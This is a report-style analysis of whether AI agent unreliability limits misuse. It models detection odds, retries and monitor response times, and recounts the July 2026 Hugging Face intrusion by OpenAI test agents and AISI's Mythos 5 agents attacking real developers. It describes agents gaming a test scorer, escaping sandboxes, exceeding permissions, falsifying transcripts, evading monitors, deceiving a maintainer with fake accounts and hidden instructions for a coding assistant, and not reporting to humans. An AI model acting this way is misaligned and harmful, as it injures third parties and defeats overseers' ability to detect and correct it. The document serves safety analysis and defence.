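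Identifying the culprit matters mostly because it affects what the owner does next. If an agent has used a developer's credential, its actions may be logged under the developer's name. An owner who suspects a careless employee or an outside hacker might replace the key but leave the agent running with access to the new one.

A misuse has to survive a deliberate search only if its aim is lasting, such as continued control of a network. Any other misuse can be detected and still succeed if it finishes before anyone stops it. Premise 5 therefore matters only where noticing an error leads someone to act in time to stop the misuse.

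### Many small chances of notice

Staying completely unnoticed is difficult in a long operation because every action carries some risk. Let *d* be the chance that somebody notices any one action. If these chances are independent, the probability that *N* actions all go unnoticed is

(1 − *d*)^*N*.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*d*) of attracting notice. The agent then has a 37% chance of staying unnoticed. That falls to about 1 in 22,000 if *d* is ten times higher, and rises to 90% if *d* is ten times lower. A tenfold error in estimating *d* can therefore make an operation look much safer or much riskier than it is.

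When agents work together, each one's risk of being noticed adds to the group's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. If each message had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed, the chance that none would be noticed is below 0.1%. The exchange still went on for days, so either the risk per message was far lower or noticing a message didn't lead anyone to stop the exchange.

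In practice, the chances are not independent. A monitor (software, often another AI model, that reviews what agents do) may miss one kind of action every time. Suppose half of all companies never notice a certain kind of misuse, and the other half notice 2 in every 10,000 such actions. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but an agent that takes 10,000 actions at a randomly chosen company now stays unnoticed 57% of the time instead of 37%. Its chance of staying unnoticed is 100% at half of the companies and 14% at the rest, so the average detection rate, like an average error rate, is a poor guide to any particular target.

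### Retries as a race

Retries can carry an unreliable agent through a long chain of stages, but on a watched system each retry has a price. Suppose a try at a stage succeeds with probability *p*, somebody notices the try with probability *d* whether or not it succeeds, and the operation ends as soon as anybody notices. A try then has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds unnoticed, with probability *p*(1 − *d*).
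- It fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the agent tries again.
- Somebody notices, with probability *d*.

The agent is in a race to succeed before anybody notices. Adding up its chances of winning on the first try, the second try and so on gives

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

With *p* at 10% and *d* at 2%, the agent passes a stage unnoticed 83% of the time, even though it fails nine tries out of ten. It passes ten such stages in a row 16% of the time. If *d* rises to 20%, it passes one stage unnoticed 29% of the time and ten in a row about four times in a million.

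The table gives the chance of passing ten stages unnoticed for agents of different reliability.

| Chance that a try succeeds | *d* = 0.1% | *d* = 2% | *d* = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 91% | 16% | 0.0004% |
| 50% | 98% | 67% | 2% |
| 90% | 99% | 80% | 9% |
| 100% | 99% | 82% | 11% |

When almost nobody is watching, an agent that usually fails does nearly as well as one that never fails, but at 2% the difference is large. Unreliability therefore protects a company mainly where somebody watches for mistakes. In the right-hand column, even a flawless agent is noticed about nine times in ten, so monitoring provides most of the protection and the agent's errors provide the rest.

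The table assumes that successful and failed tries are equally conspicuous, but successes are often harder to notice. A request that a valid credential permits looks much like ordinary work, while a refused request may raise an alert. If only failures can be noticed, the formula becomes the earlier one for shutdowns. With a 20% chance of notice per failure, an agent that succeeds on 10% of its tries passes ten stages about 3 times in 100,000, and one that succeeds on 90% passes them 80% of the time. In this case, Premise 5 is strongest when the agent is unreliable, and the protection almost disappears as the agent improves.

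Speed matters too, but success rates from tests without defenders don't reflect it. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would stay unnoticed through a run of median length 20% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 1% of the time. The 10% is invented, but at any fixed hourly risk the slower model would do worse, although the two have the same success rate on the undefended range.

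### METR's assessment inside four AI companies

To use any of these formulas, we need some idea of how well real companies monitor their agents and how well the agents hide. The best evidence on both comes from METR's assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026.

METR's finding that agents could not hide or defend a rogue deployment applies only to large deployments at companies that already suspect something and have made the search a priority. METR thought agents could plausibly start a small one, and it did not conclude that a company would notice it in the ordinary course of business.

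In METR's tests, agents were weak at stealth and at modelling an adversary, and concealment requires both. An agent that can't predict what defenders will notice has little control over *d* and can't tell when another try has become too dangerous.

METR also tested the software that monitors Anthropic's agents for severe misbehaviour. One of its researchers spent several weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, trying to defeat the monitors while playing the part of a rogue model. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but the researcher's notes and brainstorming were private. If the monitors had been able to read these, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

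This is a serious handicap for an agent, because it does much of its planning in writing. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without it. An agent whose reasoning is monitored therefore has to avoid notice while planning, before any intrusion begins. For this reason, METR judged that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, even though a person had done it easily.

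The protection depends on the reasoning accurately reflecting what the agent is doing. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training might have taught models to write a harmless-looking version of their thoughts. METR ran its own experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, and judged that monitoring it would probably work. It also found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although the systems varied in quality.

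Most of the misbehaviour METR had seen didn't have to last, because an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut only has to get past whoever checks the result. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. So the most reassuring part of METR's conclusion, that agents could not sustain a large hidden deployment, is about something agents had shown little sign of attempting.

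### What changed by the autumn

METR had expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, but its next assessment exercise examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model's aims match what its developers want. Neither exercise updated the spring finding about what agents could hide, and the models in that finding are now about nine months old.

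The July attack on Hugging Face provides more recent evidence. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August examining the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. The agents had extensively researched how to falsify these transcripts, and about 7% of those the investigators evaluated, or roughly 90, were false in places. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale.

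The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and trying to fool its automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The agents put great effort into hiding from it, but left tens of thousands of messages for human investigators to find.

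That fits METR's earlier finding that agents are poor at predicting an opponent. But it also shows that some agents will work hard at concealment and some of their attempts succeed technically. If the agents had understood who would later read the records, the same effort might have damaged the investigation much more.

The 7% figure is somewhat uncertain because it counts only the falsifications the investigators found, and better ones would be harder to find. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity.

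In October, Rein (2026) of METR wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents "still seem relatively bad at concealing their misbehavior from human reviewers". The year's incidents had left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. But such records help investigators only if the agent can't alter them, so he argued that companies should protect the systems that store and display agents' activity as carefully as any other critical security system. An investigation that begins weeks after the event depends almost entirely on those records, so an agent that could change them would have a much better chance of staying hidden during a deliberate search.

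### Watching closely enough

The main reply to premise 5 is that much misuse happens where nobody is watching closely. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology in December 2026, argued that the ability to detect a loss of control over AI has not kept pace with what AI can do. It followed a summer in which agents broke out of tests and reached real systems. Human approval can be just as weak a defence. If users approve 93% of an agent's permission requests, as one vendor reported, many of them are probably not reading each request carefully.

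The chance of being noticed also depends on which models a company uses. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could pursue a second task while working on an assigned software task. Another model reviewed the agent's actions and flagged runs in which it seemed to be pursuing the second task. The monitor's accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps the old monitor may therefore change *d* unintentionally, and an estimate of how often the monitor would catch misuse could be out of date within months.

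More sensitive monitoring produces more false alarms, because honest agents also do unusual things. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them. Its staff then have 100 false alarms to review every day. If they raise the threshold for an alert to reduce that number, they also raise the chance of missing a real misuse.

Even a quick alarm doesn't stop an agent until somebody acts on it. Rein links to an OpenAI report about an agent that reached an outside service without permission. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours.

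This was probably a good response. It would have stopped even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, about halfway through. But an agent whose only task was to copy one file would have had ample time to finish while the reviewer was still reading.

A small calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose each hour of a misuse has a chance *s* of passing without an alarm, the misuse takes *L* hours, and defenders need *r* hours to stop it after the first alarm. The chance that nobody notices anything is *s*^*L*. But an alarm in the last *r* hours comes too late, so the chance that the misuse reaches its goal is

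*s*^(*L* − *r*)

if *L* is greater than *r*. If it isn't, the misuse always finishes.

If a five-hour misuse has an even chance of raising an alarm in each hour, it goes unnoticed only 3% of the time. It reaches its goal 25% of the time if the defenders need three hours to respond, and always if they need five. If they need 15 minutes, it succeeds about 4% of the time, barely more often than it goes unnoticed.

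A company can cut its response time to nearly zero by having software suspend an agent as soon as an alarm goes off. But every false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work, which would happen 100 times a day at the company in the example above. That company could reserve automatic suspension for agents with broad credentials, because they can complete a misuse fastest and a human reviewer is most likely to respond too late.

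## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used exposed credentials to break into Hugging Face, though no person had told them to. They completed a long series of stages on real systems and gained administrator access to some of them. According to the argument from unreliability, agents would almost certainly fail before getting that far. The agents never achieved the goal of the break-in, however.

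In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind the company had found from its models. The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report, the investigation by Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood Research, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

### Warnings in May and June

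OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet. Many tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the agents download packages from a shared internal server. The trouble began with the shared credential OpenAI gave them for these routine downloads.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on the package server asking for it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. The agents had turned the server into a message board without exploiting any flaw. They used their credential for something OpenAI had not intended.

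By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. On 26 May, agents also found six exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July intrusion.

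The next escalation came on 26 June, when agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator rights over the package server. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack, then retrieve a secret string, or flag, to prove that it succeeded.

A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the suspicious traffic to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents kept their access for another week, until the volume of their activity brought the server down late on 4 July.

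While investigating the outage, OpenAI found that agents had administrator control. It took the server offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a clean replacement. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

### From the internet to administrator access

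OpenAI's researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran an internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table lists the main stages. The times for the start of the main board and the cut-off come from Wijk and colleagues, and the rest come from OpenAI's report.

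| Time (UTC) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the replacement server |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code on a machine that a customer rents from Modal, a cloud company |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the board |
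| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data, including further credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents have administrator access to several groups of machines |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |

The agents went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, less than two days after one of them posted the 14 credentials. Those credentials belonged to ordinary users and opened only their accounts. The agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems by combining the credentials with weaknesses in how the company processed datasets.

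By the time they lost access, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also held credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, uses Hugging Face's records to give a total of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including preparations outside Hugging Face's systems. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

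Three hours after the first message on the message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### How the companies found out

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They think an external process probably killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline.

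Other agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, after the attackers had spread through its systems over a weekend. A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts had connected the signals. The company recognised that AI agents were behind the attack but didn't know which model they ran or who had launched them.

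OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI found out about the intrusion because agents had also been attacking its own systems. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets that day, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting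 the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

### What went wrong for the agents

The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on ExploitGym. Within hours of starting the main board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But the research paper describing the test had misled them into expecting the scorer to check their methods, so they spent most of their effort from then on trying to fool that check. They thought Hugging Face might store records of other agents' attempts, and hoped to learn more about the scorer from them.

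Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had generated. If so, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to get around an obstacle that did not exist. By 13 July, they had still found no general way to fool the scorer.

The group achieved intermediate goals, such as getting onto the internet and into Hugging Face, but not the purpose those goals served. OpenAI's report gives a different impression when it says the group successfully completed its objectives.

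Smaller failures were also common. Several agents ended their own runs by accident or through risky experiments. On 9 July, one agent told the others to stop a particular experiment because every volunteer had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours, although the investigators did not confirm that the experiment was the cause. Another agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently and promised to report back, but never did. The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, but succeeded only on a small scale.

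The agents also interfered with each other's work. To protect shared tools, they made rules that let one agent own a job and others veto a change. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had overwritten shared files despite its request to leave them alone. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. After that, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically.

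The agents' theories were often wrong. When some of their environments began to reset without explanation, one agent inferred a regular schedule from very little data and told others to prepare for the next reset, which did not come when predicted. Other agents soon pointed out the mistake. The agents' false belief about the scorer damaged their plans far more and lasted throughout the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

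### Failure as a motive

According to premise 1, agents often fail tasks that take a skilled person hours. Results from ExploitGym support this. For 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), no model in OpenAI's tests had ever produced a correct answer.

These failures made the intrusion more likely. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI concluded that the hardest tasks were a major reason agents began to probe their environment. The more reasoning an agent was allowed, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

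Some of these tasks probably had no legitimate solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 22% unless the estimate is too high or some of the "correct" answers were reached another way.

If a permitted task is impossible, any forbidden route that works is easier, and a persistent agent will keep looking until it finds one. One agent gave its reasons for continuing the attack as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The argument from unreliability does not account for such cases, because it assumes that an agent that fails a permitted task would also fail at a forbidden one of similar length.

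The agents' record on ordinary long tasks was also a poor guide to what they could do here. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule, which would not suggest that it could help take over part of a company's network. But it contributed little to the main line of attack. One agent running Sol repeated the break-in on a different Hugging Face server, but the company's access controls blocked its attempts to see more than that server and its own credentials allowed. The research model did most of the damage, and the investigators could not measure its horizon because they could not run it themselves.

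### A long chain that survived its errors

The intrusion clearly fits premise 2, that such misuse is long. It has no measured task horizon, because nobody has timed a human expert doing the same thing. But hundreds of agents spent the second half of 11 July on it, which adds up to thousands of hours of work, even if much of it was duplicated.

The agents on the board pooled their attempts instead of each starting from nothing, so the intrusion's length did not have the effect predicted in premise 3. Credentials from a Hugging Face server were on the board 26 minutes after the server first disclosed them. Another agent then repeated the method and posted instructions.

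The next stage was running commands on a Hugging Face server, and no individual agent had to be reliable for the group to achieve it. Hundreds of agents turned to the attack around noon on 11 July, and one of them succeeded about four hours later. If 300 agents had each made one independent attempt, a 1 in 400 chance of success per attempt would have given the group better than even odds. Copies of the same model are far from independent, so the real chance per attempt may have been higher.

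Premise 4, that agents seldom recover from errors, held for some runs but not for the group. An agent that crashed itself could not recover, but its failure did little harm to the others, and they sometimes learned from it. After the agent that had promised to report back disappeared, others posted a warning not to repeat its experiment, and later agents were much more cautious.

The agents also recovered from losing the tools and coordinators they depended on most. OpenAI wiped the first message board and revoked their administrator access on 5 and 6 July. New agents were online by just after midnight on 8 July and had another board by that afternoon. Activity fell sharply when all eleven main coordinators stopped on 12 July, but the remaining agents joined Hugging Face's private network and copied its source code nearly a day later.

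Part of the explanation is that agents left notes for their successors. The agent that started the main board was running low on budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It sent the new agent a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then became one of the board's main organisers, and at first sent about a fifth of the work assignments on it.

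On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI points out that these agents did not need a permanent foothold because they could create new credentials whenever they liked. A failed run can therefore leave behind material that makes later misuse easier, unless somebody finds and removes it.

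### What a lone agent could not have done

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This judgment covered the wider campaign to cheat the scorer, including its shared tools for using the internet, not only the attack on Hugging Face.

Their clearest examples are experiments that a single agent could not run. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scorer treats that answer. Using the board, an agent could arrange for information to reach the others after its run ended. Some agents recruited volunteers, looking for ones that had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One volunteer with a large remaining budget hesitated, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice its run.

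These experiments revealed some information about the scorer, including the beginning of the command that started it, but they were aimed at the wrong problem. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, and that judging how difficult each milestone was would take further experiments.

It is less clear whether one agent could have broken into Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the same agent found the user credentials on 10 July and discovered how to extract internal data the next morning. A different agent was the first to run commands that afternoon, and it then coordinated many others. OpenAI's report attributes the main chain of compromise to "an instance" of the research model, which could mean one agent performed most of the stages.

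If so, the board mattered mainly because it supplied tools and saved time. An agent working alone might have followed the same route over several weeks if its budget lasted and nobody noticed. But it might also have stayed stuck forever if it lacked one necessary idea. The evidence doesn't settle which is more likely, so a company that prevents its agents from communicating may still be exposed to a similar intrusion.

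Pooling also depended on the agents' willingness to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% joined the attack. Many freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. But most agents never reached the board. The 1,200 that did were 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and less if it launched more.

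### Alarms that did not stop the agents

Concealment should have been the weak point of an operation like this. Hundreds of agents worked on the same target at once, and their activity crashed a server and set off alerts at both companies. If Premise 5 is right, their mistakes should have given them away early.

Before the agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July, OpenAI had its internal team's observation from May, the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July. As Sabin reports, the company missed some warning signs and did not act on others. The people who investigated the June alert correctly identified both the test and the message board. They had what they needed to stop the agents but did not think it necessary.

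OpenAI responded much more strongly to the outage, but treated the problem as a flaw in one server. It repaired the route that the agents had used and restarted the tests two days later, without asking why the agents had tried to get out or whether they would try again. Blocking one route did little because the agents had thousands of attempts left, and they found another almost immediately.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and an alert alone would not have been enough, since staff had already seen one and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, a change that may matter as much as the new monitor.

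On 19 July, OpenAI noticed the agents while they were still running but did not stop them before they read the 956 secrets. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, and the agents read the secrets at 14:43. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

Hugging Face acted more quickly against the agents on its systems, but still took about two days from the first disclosure of its data on the Saturday morning. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company's records show over 11,500 actions by the agents on 11 and 12 July alone. The chance that any single action led to the agents' removal seems to have been around 1 in 10,000, low enough for a long operation to get far, though one case can't establish a rate.

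Hugging Face also lost some time trying to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

The agents only partly got away with the intrusion. Hugging Face noticed and the agents lost their access, but they had already taken the private data, and for about a week after the cut-off nobody knew whose agents they were. Such an intrusion would have been enough to steal Hugging Face's source code, but not to gain lasting control of the company.

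The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks at both companies, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. The clearest signs were harmless-looking descriptions that agents attached to malicious uploads. The agents' success therefore shows that they could get a long way without trying to hide from people, but it provides little evidence about whether they could hide from a security team that was looking for them.

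The investigators searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none of them did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to report it and didn't look for one. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity to be malicious, but it apparently told no one. A plot among 1,200 people would probably fail because somebody would report it, whereas adding more agents made this operation noisier without adding the usual risk of an informer.

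### How far the case applies elsewhere

Most public information about the warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the later attack on its own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Forlini points out that OpenAI left the prompt it gave the agents out of its own report. The investigators describe the instructions only in general terms, saying that the agents were to use one specified flaw and that any other approach would count as a failure.

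The investigation was also short, and AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of lying but could not rule it out. They suspect that the model's summaries were too charitable or made the attacking agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. The basic course of the intrusion is more certain, because Hugging Face reconstructed it separately from its own logs.

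The setting made an intrusion more likely than it would be in most companies. The agents' assigned task was to hack something, so they were already looking for flaws and had the knowledge to exploit them. An agent that processes invoices would have to depart much further from its task to do the same. The agents also had very large budgets, and some of them ran for days. Few companies run tens of thousands of agents at once on problems that may have no solution.

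The research model was also unusual because OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. Some of its training took place while agents could use the earlier message board. OpenAI later found that agents in training had sometimes earned rewards for solving tasks by going beyond the limits set for them, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. But customers also want persistence and teamwork in agents that do long jobs, so later products may share these traits.

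OpenAI had switched off or reduced several safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's products and without the usual instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary tests after the incident, the company restored those instructions and the software that normally surrounds its coding agent, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold.

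That result concerns what agents are inclined to do, and their ability to carry out an intrusion may be unchanged. Still, a hundredfold reduction would have left about 12 agents on the message board instead of 1,200. They might never have found each other, and if they had, they would have had far fewer attempts to pool.

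## Attempts that failed or stopped early

Twelve days after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents, agents that AISI was testing began to act against real people and organisations, but they failed. The incident lasted from 25 to 28 July 2026. It is the best-documented case supporting the argument from unreliability, although the agents' own errors explain only part of the failure.

### AISI's test

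AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare one of its cyber ranges with a new, harder one. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't cover what they were allowed to do on the internet. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who read the prompt, argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the agents found loopholes in the rules and didn't break any of them.

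AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

AISI's set-up made these actions easier. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, which meant that, unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't have to get out of a sandbox first. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, AISI gave agents the wrong instructions by mistake, which made the task look impossible by permitted means. That may have pushed them towards forbidden routes, as the hardest ExploitGym tasks did, but some agents took such routes even with the right instructions.

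### An attack on the wrong project

The longest sequence came from a single Mythos 5 run, which lasted 34.5 hours and included seven of the 19 actions, according to AISI's technical report. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that it began when the agent found a web domain in the records of its test environment, then noticed that a real software developer's email address used the same domain. The agent concluded that infecting the developer's public projects would give it control of a machine in the range, but the projects had nothing to do with the test.

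The agent chose a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that the victim will install. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submitted a pull request (a proposed change) to the myNetwork project. The agent claimed the change fixed a crash, but it would have downloaded malware. The agent also filed a false bug report on a second project, with hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant, and emailed two developers under invented names. Some emails carried malicious files meant to capture GitHub credentials, which would have let the agent approve its own change.

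Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and publicly warned the maintainer, but the agent denied everything. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed a mistake. The agent also used a second invented account to vouch for the first. It had planned to post this comment a few minutes after the first account's, so that the two would look independent.

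Demir later said he had not realised he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies from two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the pull request.

The agent put far more effort into deceiving people than the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and it came close to persuading a careful reader. But its lies could not change what the code did when somebody ran it. An agent that misuses a credential inside a company may not face this kind of check, because its actions don't need public approval from a stranger.

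It is unclear whether the agent had identified its victims as real. At one point it reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but at other points it treated what it saw as part of the test.

### What stopped the agents

The maintainer's refusal protected the project's users, but the agent's plan had failed many hours earlier, when it picked the wrong target. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the agent would have infected a real project and been no closer to the flag. The agent could see no evidence that the project was irrelevant, and agents seldom recover from errors of that kind. An agent trying to infect that project would not have made this mistake, and only other people's caution could have stopped it.

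A member of the public ran the code hidden in one of the agent's bug reports in an isolated container. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent briefly had full control inside the container, tried to keep its access and watched for GitHub credentials, but recovered nothing. The container was a technical barrier, but the person used it only because they were suspicious of the report.

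GitHub's defences stopped some attempts. The site suspended an agent's account after the agent created several malicious repositories, and the agent appealed. GitHub also restricted some network traffic, but the agent got around this by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

The agent was caught because it used Tor. AISI's security tools flagged the traffic on the morning of 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. This supports premise 5, since a method that hid the agent from one defender exposed it to another. But AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, and the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so an agent that needed only a day would have finished before the alert.

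AISI says that several attempts failed only narrowly, because the outcome depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Suppose an agent sends malicious changes to 20 projects, and each maintainer has a 95% chance of refusing. If the maintainers decide independently and nobody warns the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one accepts.

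A reader who summarised the technical report in a comment on Schneier's post says that some runs used up their tokens, and that Mythos 5 did not get the flag in any of its nine runs with unsanctioned actions. Nine failures are too few to show that success was almost impossible, because an agent with a 28% chance of success per run would fail nine times in a row about 5% of the time.

### What the agents left for each other

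AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but every agent could reach GitHub. One agent left public messages there offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them.

This sharing also occurred between different companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left publicly readable, and used it to check whether a machine in the range was contacting GitHub or some other service for updates. In its other unsanctioned action, Sol made a server in its own environment reachable from the internet and loaded it with code to exploit a known flaw. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

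Agents that run separately can still pool their progress if they can all write to the same public site. In this incident, the shared material didn't lead to a known success, perhaps because it helped with accounts and tools rather than with the range itself. Chaos Labs reports that one Mythos 5 run created 145 GitHub repositories, so cleaning up after a failed run can take substantial work. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left.

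### Cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

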